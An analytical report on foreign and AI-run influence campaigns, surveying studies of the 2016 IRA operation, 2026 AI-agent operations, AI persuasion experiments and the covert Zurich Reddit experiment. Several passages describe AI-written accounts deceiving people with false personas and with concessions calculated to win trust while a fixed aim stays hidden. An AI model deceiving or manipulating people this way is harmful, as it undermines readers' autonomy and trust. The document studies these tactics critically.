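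At least 37 million Facebook users and 3 million Instagram users saw something from these networks. Three of the 49 accounted for more than 70% of the people reached. The largest belonged to Rally Forge, an American marketing firm that ran fake profiles for the non-profit Turning Point USA. Its own accounts reached 1.3 million Facebook users, but 13 million saw its posts because unaffiliated accounts reshared them. As on Twitter, views were concentrated among a few users, and 1% of users accounted for 55% of views on Facebook and 96% on Instagram. Among survey participants who saw any of this material in the last weeks before the election, it made up an average of 0.3% of the political content they viewed on Facebook.

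Appel and colleagues also had survey answers from 72,962 people, but only two networks had reached enough of them to analyse. Both were money-making operations, one from Kosovo and one from North Macedonia. People who had seen their posts were worse at telling true claims from false ones, but most of this difference disappeared when the researchers reweighted the people who had not seen the posts to match those who had, on characteristics such as age, ideology, trust in the media and earlier browsing. For the Kosovo network, the remaining difference was −0.022 on the scale of factual knowledge, with a 95% interval from −0.048 to 0.005.

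So most of the original difference came from who the viewers were. Appel and colleagues warn against treating the remaining difference as evidence for or against an effect, because a modest unmeasured difference between the groups could change the conclusion. The same caution applies to the two Twitter studies, because their confidence intervals account for random sampling error but not for unmeasured reasons why some people saw more of a campaign than others.

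### Experiments with campaign material

Random assignment removes that problem. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, took six articles from covert campaigns, probably run by or for Russia or Iran, and tested them on 8,221 American adults. One article claimed that most American drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians, and another that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the border wall. Among people who had not read the relevant article, 24.4% agreed with its main claim, compared with 47.4% of those who had read it.

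The increase of 23 percentage points is much larger than any effect in the observational studies, but unlike ordinary social media users, participants were shown a whole article, on a subject most of them probably knew little about, and answered a question about its main claim straight afterwards. The experiment shows that covert propaganda can persuade people who read it, but did not measure how many people would come across it, finish it and still believe it a month later.

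Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026), in *Foreign influencer operations*, tested exposure in conditions closer to normal use. They built a copy of TikTok and had more than 8,500 Americans use it for four minutes. They randomly assigned participants to feeds that included videos by pro-China influencers, videos from Chinese state media, or neither. Most participants could skip any video. Each extra minute of influencer videos raised favourability towards China by about 0.1 on a 4-point scale, while each extra minute of state media lowered it by 0.05. Neither kind of video changed how many people clicked to sign a petition condemning the Chinese government over the Tiananmen massacre.

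The experiment does not measure the effect of fake accounts, because these influencers were openly pro-China and the researchers did not establish that anyone was directing them, but it suggests why a government might want to speak through someone else. However, the influencers mostly praised China's cities and technology, whereas some state videos attacked the United States, so Incerti and colleagues could not separate the effect of the messenger from that of the message.

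### Small effects and close elections

Even a very small effect could matter in an election as close as the one in 2016. Eady and colleagues respond that the predicted change in the vote for Trump was below 0.7 percentage points in 95% of their simulations, less than his 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin, which they call his closest state. But his margin in Michigan was smaller, at about 0.2 points.

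If the true effect was at the top of their 90% interval, 0.78% of Twitter users switched from Clinton to Trump. Each switch changes the gap between the candidates by two votes, so the gap among Twitter users would have changed by 1.56 points. About 21% of adults used Twitter. If they voted at the same rate as everyone else, the gap in the whole electorate would have changed by roughly 0.33 points. That is more than Trump's margin in Michigan but less than half his margin in Wisconsin or Pennsylvania, and Clinton needed to win several states to change the result.

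The calculation applies a national estimate to individual states and leaves out Facebook, where the IRA was also active. It shows only that the data cannot rule out an effect large enough to decide one very close state, and the data provide no evidence that such an effect occurred.

Another objection is that a post can appear in someone's feed without being read. If respondents scrolled past nine in ten of the Russian posts, we can learn little from the study about how persuasive a post is when someone reads it. That objection is fair, but it matters less for judging the campaign as a whole, because a campaign's success depends partly on whether people read its posts.

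The list of Russian accounts may also have been incomplete. Serafino, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Suspended accounts align with the Internet Research Agency misinformation campaign*, found a group of suspended accounts that shared similar material and outnumbered the IRA's by 60 to one. Their activity helped predict later reposts by undecided users and weak supporters of either candidate. If some of these accounts belonged to campaigns, Eady and colleagues may have counted some exposed people as unexposed. But Twitter suspends accounts for many reasons, the researchers checked for suspensions only in 2023, and the fact that one group posted before another does not show that the first influenced the second.

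### Effects on people who never saw a post

All these surveys compare people by what appeared in their own feeds, so someone who hears a campaign's argument only from a friend counts as unexposed. News reports and politicians can spread a message even further. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a Russian-run website, DC Weekly, that posed as an American news outlet. One of its false stories claimed that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people, including members of Congress, repeated the claim on social media.

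*Disinformation*, a review by the British research centre CREST of lessons from the 2024 "year of elections", describes direct exposure to influence campaigns in the United States as tiny and concludes that if the campaigns work, they must do so through other routes. It adds that there is little direct evidence of effects and that researchers have hardly studied campaigns in places at war.

In *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds*, Almond, Du and Vogel (2022) tried to measure indirect effects by comparing Russian public holidays with other days. They found that the IRA's English-language tweeting fell by about 35% on the holidays. Americans don't observe these holidays, so regular changes in American politics on those days might be due to the drop in trolling. On PredictIt, a betting market open only to Americans, the Republicans' implied chance of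 winning in 2016 was about 0.9 percentage points lower on the holidays, and the Democrats' was higher by about the same amount.

The design is clever, but the evidence is thin. The analysis covers only 15 holidays, so a few coincidences could produce the result. In 2016, for example, Republican caucuses or primaries took place on 23 February and 8 March, and the Orlando nightclub shooting happened on 12 June. Betting odds also forecast a distant result, so one quiet day in St Petersburg should hardly change them, particularly when anyone can look up the date in advance. The drop may show that traders reacted to the mood on Twitter, rather than that voters changed their minds. Almond and colleagues found no effect on the 2020 odds or on the general mood of English-language tweets.

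A campaign can also have an effect because people find out about it. Eady and colleagues suggest that the IRA's greatest success may have been convincing Americans that it had succeeded. Years of argument over whether Russia got Trump elected may have weakened trust in elections, and perhaps made people more willing to believe claims of fraud in 2020. Verasight's *A third think a foreign country could succeed* reports an October 2024 poll of 1,000 American adults, in which 35% thought a foreign country trying to change the outcome of the coming presidential election would be likely to succeed and 28% thought it unlikely.

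The poll shows that the belief is common, but it doesn't show where the belief came from or whether it lowers trust. An experiment could test part of the idea by randomly assigning people to read that a campaign had swayed voters, that it had failed, or nothing about it, and then asking how much they trusted the election result. If the first group trusted it least, exaggerated reports of a campaign's success would be helping the campaign by lowering trust in elections.

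### Whether a null result bears on kind or on size

Ordinary campaign messages have very small effects too. Bail and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of field experiments that estimated the average effect of campaign contact in American general elections at zero. Eady and colleagues cite estimates of about 0.7 percentage points for the effect of Facebook advertisements or campaign videos on vote choice, and about 0.01 standard deviations for the effect of targeted advertisements on people's views of an issue. Their own tests could rule out only effects at least 20 times as large as the estimate for targeted advertisements. Their study therefore can't show whether the IRA's posts were as persuasive as professional advertising or not persuasive at all.

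The null results are also consistent with the models in which a stubborn agent eventually brings everyone to its opinion, because this can happen very slowly. Under DeGroot averaging, a group that starts at 0 and gives a weight of 0.001 to a bot fixed at 1 will eventually converge to 1, but after 14 rounds it has only reached 0.014. If the standard deviation of opinion is 0.2, that is a shift of 0.07 standard deviations, well within the range that Eady and colleagues could not rule out.

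These results put an upper limit on how much the Russian posts influenced people, but they don't show whether that influence differed in kind from that of ordinary users, because none of the survey studies compared Russian posts with similar posts by real Americans. Eady and colleagues' data might allow this comparison, since they include everything that the respondents' contacts posted. A researcher could find real partisan accounts that posted about the same subjects as often as the IRA's did, and test whether exposure to them predicted changes in opinion any better than exposure to the IRA's accounts. But both estimates would probably be close to zero, and a sample of 1,496 people is far too small to distinguish such small effects.

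The reaction to a campaign's discovery depends on who controlled the accounts. If real Americans had written all of the IRA's posts, readers might have responded to them in the same way, but there would have been no foreign operation for the Senate to investigate and no argument about whether one had decided the election. The same posts from ordinary users therefore could not have caused any loss of trust that followed from that argument.

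## AI-run accounts that adapt their messages while keeping a fixed aim

In 2016 the Internet Research Agency paid people to write its accounts' replies. Language models can now write them, so one controller can run thousands of accounts that answer criticism, concede a point or change persona while pursuing the same aim. By contrast, the bots in most models of opinion show everyone the same opinion in every round.

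### Separating the opinion from the aim

A model of an adaptive account needs two numbers where the classic bot has one. Let *g* be the opinion the controller wants Ana to hold, and *y* the opinion the account shows her. For the classic bot, *y* always equals *g*. For an adaptive account, *y* depends on what Ana has said, and so may *w*, the weight she gives the account. If her own opinion is *x*, the account moves her in one round of averaging by

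w × (y − x).

Suppose Ana is at 0.4 and the controller wants her to support the tram line fully, so g = 1. An account that posts 1 and gets a weight of 0.05 moves her by 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03. An account that admits the roadworks will be miserable, and so comes across as 0.55, needs a weight above 0.20 to move her further, because 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03. Here, conceding the point helps the controller only if it makes Ana trust the account enough to give it more than four times the weight.

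Conceding points helps the account more under bounded confidence, where Ana would ignore an account at 1. Suppose she ignores any opinion more than 0.2 from her own. An account that always stays 0.15 above her, and to which she gives half the weight, moves her up by 0.075 in each exchange. After six exchanges she has moved from 0.4 to 0.85, which is close enough to 1 for the account to argue for it openly.

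The shifting agents that Tarantino and colleagues simulated also moved in steps, but on a preset schedule. An account that reads Ana's replies can wait if she hesitates, and move faster with Ben. If Ana and Ben compare its messages, they may notice that it tells them different things, so its controller has a reason to use a separate persona for each.

The account's aim is fixed, so it is as stubborn as the classic bot, although its posts don't show this. As with the shifting agents, the long-run formula for stubborn agents applies only once the account settles at *g*. In this case, people's weights must also settle.

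A researcher who sees only the posts could easily mistake the exchange for two people persuading each other, because the account goes from 0.55 to 1 as Ana goes from 0.4 to 0.85.

Ordinary people also adapt what they say while keeping a fixed aim. A canvasser may agree with a voter that the roadworks will be awful before asking for their vote. But she usually says whom she works for, and she can hold only one conversation at a time.

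### What investigators documented in 2026

Writing in The New York Times on 18 September, Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) reported in *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* that both countries, and groups in Israel, had used AI agents to run such campaigns. AI agents are programs that can operate software and complete tasks on their own, and these ran on Chinese models that anyone can download and modify. According to unnamed American officials, hundreds of agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts about politics. The officials called the campaigns crude but said they were among the first in which agents using Chinese models had handled every stage.

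*Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a republished version of the investigation, reports that the Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans in major cities and had nearly 80,000 followers. They tagged journalists and politicians and spread memes and views hostile to the Republican Party.

Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published the month before, describes what seems to be the same network. It had 4 Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts, about 79,400 followers, and personas in cities such as San Diego and Atlanta, and it also tagged journalists and politicians. But Meta says human operators ran the accounts and AI generated only some of the content. If it is the same network, the two sources disagree about how much the agents did, and a handful of people could run 35 accounts.

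One of the Israeli campaigns came from IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded by former employees of the spyware firm NSO Group. An American official said that its agents had created thousands of accounts, which commented on posts about the coming Israeli election, some supporting Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and others opposing him. According to The Jerusalem Post's (2026) summary of the investigation, IntelEye co-founder Maor Sellek replied that the company had bought 10,000 accounts, of which only about 1,000 worked, and had handed them to agents built on the Chinese model DeepSeek. He said the agents had left comments to boost engagement, without much success. He denied that IntelEye runs influence campaigns and called the work defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards.

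Posting on both sides would be odd for a bot meant to promote one opinion. It fits a test, as IntelEye says, but also a campaign to inflame an argument or gain followers in both camps. When accounts can argue any position, their posts are poor evidence of what their controller wants. Whatever the aim, the people who read the comments had not agreed to take part in a test.

Meta also removed a larger commercial network based in Israel, with 215 Facebook and 1,044 Instagram accounts, without naming a company behind it. Its targets included France, Britain, Australia and several African countries. In a method the operators called "Mother-Child", clusters of automated accounts used an AI service to write comments that suited each post, to make the network's main accounts look popular and reach more people. The supporting accounts were there to raise counts, so they didn't need to persuade anyone.

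Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers nine influence operations that used Claude, the company's model. In one, the French advertising agency LKM Company ran about 70 fake news websites, a matching X account for each, and more than 250 commenting accounts. It had Claude rewrite the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences. Its position depended on who was paying, although Anthropic could not confirm who the clients were. The client set the aim, which presumably stayed fixed for as long as the contract lasted.

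In another case, an Istanbul technology company used Claude to build a platform for managing about 1,000 fake X accounts aimed mainly at Malaysia. The software made new accounts behave normally for a while before using them, and it profiled voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. It also let the operator choose how many artificial views a politician's account received, and one request was for a million views for the prime minister.

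Anthropic only briefly mentions the case closest to the adaptive account in the model. Someone cloned a real activist's account and used the copy to hold live conversations with his contacts inside Iran. Like a hijacked account, the copy would have had the influence that the activist already had.

Some evidence points away from a surge of automated accounts. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* reports that Russian and Chinese inauthentic accounts on X halved their posting between 2024 and 2026. The number of accounts varied between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country, without a major increase. The company concludes that the accounts' controllers probably use AI to improve posts and are not widely using agents to create accounts. But it can count only the accounts it has identified, and accounts with better-written and fewer posts may be harder to find.

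### Whether these campaigns were swarms

An AI swarm is, roughly, a group of AI agents that run a campaign together and adjust it as they go. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, October 2026) reports "no clear evidence" of fully autonomous swarms conducting influence operations at scale. That seems to contradict the Times investigation from a few weeks earlier.

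Much of the disagreement comes from differing definitions of a swarm. Schroeder and colleagues require several agents that keep lasting identities or roles, share information, adapt to what happens and pursue a common goal with some independence from people. They treat each criterion as a matter of degree and sort AI-enabled campaigns into four levels. The last column of the table shows where the 2026 cases fall on this scale, as far as the published descriptions allow.

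| Level | Division of work | Documented case |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted content | People run the campaign and use a model to write, translate or vary messages | Russian state-media staff who used Claude as a sub-editor |
| Coordinated synthetic personas | People direct many accounts with separate identities | The Malaysian platform |
| Adaptive campaign | Agents change messages or targets in response to engagement, with less supervision | Possibly the campaigns in the Times |
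| Goal-revising swarm | Agents also change intermediate objectives and redistribute tasks | None |

An agent can open an account, write its posts and coordinate with other agents without learning from how readers respond. The Times could therefore be right that agents handled every stage, and Schroeder and colleagues could also be right that nobody has shown a full swarm at work. The phrase "at scale" also leaves room for both claims, because it doesn't rule out smaller operations. Meta likewise had not seen threat actors use agents extensively at scale.

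The definition does not show how much people did behind the scenes. The Times relied largely on unnamed officials, and Meta's description of what looks like the same Iranian network includes no role for AI agents. Records of the operators' instructions would show whether a person approved each post or only set the aim.

Schroeder and colleagues expect operations that combine people and models to come before autonomous ones. People would supply local knowledge and trusted accounts, while models would supply volume, translation and variety. Real users might also choose AI-written messages and post them as their own, much as some British supporters lent their profiles to campaign software in 2017. Models still do much worse in many African languages than in English, so a persona that is convincing in English may be recognizably fake in those languages. The same weakness makes it harder for platforms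 to detect campaigns in them.

Even at the highest level of the scale, agents revise only the steps towards an objective. A controller who wants Ana to support the tram line might let the agents decide to try to persuade Ben first. The aim would still be fixed, but the controller might not know what the accounts were saying that day.

### More output without more influence

DiResta (2026) points out in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but whether they affect public opinion remains in question. LKM's websites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most of those Anthropic identified drew little observable engagement from real people, as did most of the content in Anthropic's nine 2026 cases. The widest genuine reach came through state media, which already had an audience, including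 an FM station in the Central African Republic.

Anthropic sees campaigns while people are still preparing them and stopped several before they could find an audience, so its cases may understate how effective those campaigns would have become. It also cannot see operators who run downloaded models on their own computers. Meta sees campaigns once they are on its platforms. Every network in its report used generative AI in some form. A Russian network created what Meta calls "full-stack synthetic personas" for a fictitious think tank, with matching photographs, videos, biographies and research articles. It spent about $6,400 on advertising, and its Facebook pages and Instagram accounts had about 200 followers each.

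### Experiments on persuasion by conversational AI

Experiments in 2025 gave strong evidence that language models can change people's opinions in conversation. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had Americans talk to a model that argued for a candidate in the 2024 presidential election. The model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the shifts were around 10 points. The participants knew they were talking to an AI, so the effect did not depend on the model passing as human.

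Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 British adults. Conversations were 40% to 50% more persuasive than a single written message, which suggests that an account that answers readers has an advantage over a bot that only posts. Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but the most persuasive versions tended to be less accurate, which would not deter a controller willing to lie.

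Tailoring messages to the individual may matter less. Hackenburg and colleagues found that it added less than a percentage point. But Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) found in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* that the model beat human debaters only when it had personal details about its opponent. Their experiment had 900 participants, so its estimate is much less precise than Hackenburg's. It is also one of the few experiments to include a human comparison group, but its debaters were ordinary participants, and a committed activist might have done better.

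Hiding that an account is automated may do more to get people to reply than to persuade them. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed about 1,600 Americans policy arguments written by AI. The arguments were about as persuasive when correctly labelled as AI-written as when attributed to a human expert. On Reddit, however, Oda and colleagues found that people were more willing to answer an apparent person than a declared bot. Readers may also care more about who is behind a post than whether software wrote it, since many participants in the 2020 source-alert experiment became more sceptical when they learned that a foreign government was responsible.

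In all these persuasion experiments, people had agreed to take part and read what was in front of them. A disguised account has to find readers first. Suppose a network's posts appear in the feeds of 10% of voters, 1% of those voters get into a conversation, and each conversation moves a person by 4 points. The average shift among all voters is

0.10 × 0.01 × 4 = 0.004 points.

AI makes each conversation cheap for the controller, but it does not make people more inclined to argue with strangers.

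### The covert experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 comments written by language models on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. The forum's users did not know that AI had written the comments or that they were in an experiment. Some of the researchers' accounts claimed experiences that would give their arguments authority, including one that posed as a trauma counsellor, another as a male rape survivor, and another as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

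For some comments, a second model first inferred the poster's age, gender and politics from their history. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' draft, reports that these tailored comments earned a delta about 18% of the time, hardly more than the 17% for untailored ones. Comments by a model trained on arguments that had succeeded in the forum earned one about 9% of the time, compared with around 3% for ordinary users. The draft also reports that no user said they suspected AI had written the comments.

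These results show that disguised AI accounts can take part in a real discussion for months and win arguments there. They are much weaker evidence about ordinary feeds, because people in the forum had asked to be challenged and were likely to read the replies, unlike most people scrolling through political posts. A delta also records only what someone says about their opinion that day, so it can't show whether they still hold that opinion a month later.

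The comparison with ordinary users is also weak, because they include people who quickly write a single sentence. The researchers did not randomly assign some posts to a skilled person who made an equal effort, or post the same AI-written comments under an honest label, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the writing from that of the false identities. For example, an invented counsellor may persuade people because of her supposed experience, whether a person or an AI writes her comments.

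The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, after the researchers told them about it. The moderators objected that it had manipulated people without their consent and broken the forum's rule against undisclosed AI. They pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a copy of the forum's discussions without deceiving the forum's users. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level".

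The researchers replied that people who knew about the test would have behaved differently, that a person had checked each comment before posting it, and that the public needed to know what malicious users could do. The university's ethics committee had advised them to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. After the protests, the researchers decided not to publish the study, and the university said it would review such projects more strictly.

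The need for realism does not justify doing without consent altogether. Telling people which accounts are fake would defeat the purpose of the test, but researchers could recruit people who agree in advance that they may meet disguised accounts at some point in the next few months. These volunteers might be more suspicious than usual, though probably less so as the weeks went by. The test could also include real people making the same case, which the Zurich experiment did not.

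### A simulated campaign with 1,000 operators

Simulation avoids the problem of consent. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an artificial social network in which language models play both the public and the campaign. The main experiments have 10,000 simulated civilians and 1,000 operators, whose accounts can post, comment and follow others. A manager that never posts assesses the campaign's progress and sends the operators new instructions. The operators vary what they say, and civilians can trust some sources more than others, so the simulation separates the opinion an account expresses, how much influence it has and what it aims to achieve.

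Each civilian has an opinion from 0 to 10. When one reads a relevant post, another language model judges the post, and the simulator changes the opinion by

Δ = p × τ × u × r × λ × d × γ.

Here *p* is the judged persuasiveness of the post, τ is the civilian's trust in its source, *u* is a weight for that civilian, and *r* reduces the effect of seeing the same post again. λ sets how fast this kind of opinion can change, *d* is the direction of the post, and γ is the judge's confidence. For example, if p = 0.5, τ = 0.4, λ = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and the other factors are 1, the opinion rises by 0.018. Doubling λ doubles the rise to 0.036.

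Olejnik and colleagues ran each campaign 13 times and paired every run with one that had the same civilians but no operators or manager. The table shows how much further opinion moved in the campaign's direction than in the paired runs.

| Aim of the campaign | Extra shift on the 0–10 scale | Share of processed exposures that changed an opinion |
|---|---|---|
| More support for eating insects | 0.132 | 29.3% |
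| More trust in Russia | 0.130 | 33.5% |
| Less trust in public institutions | 0.336 | 90.4% |

All three shifts were statistically significant (p < 0.001), so random differences between the runs are unlikely to explain them. But the modellers chose how strongly a given exposure moves a simulated civilian, and more runs would only give a more precise estimate of the consequences of that choice. Olejnik and colleagues state that the results do not estimate real-world persuasion.

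The set-up also favours the campaign. There is one operator for every ten civilians, and about half of the civilians had some recorded interaction with an operator. The manager receives reports on how civilians' opinions are changing, whereas a real controller has to guess this from likes and replies. Language models also both write and judge the posts, so the simulated campaign may succeed with arguments that work on models but not on people.

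The paired runs compare a campaign with no campaign, so they do not show whether the operators' ability to adapt made a difference. Olejnik and colleagues could test that with a run in which 1,000 accounts repeat a fixed message. Another run could replace the operators with 1,000 civilians who sincerely hold the campaign's view, post as often as the operators did, and can change their minds.
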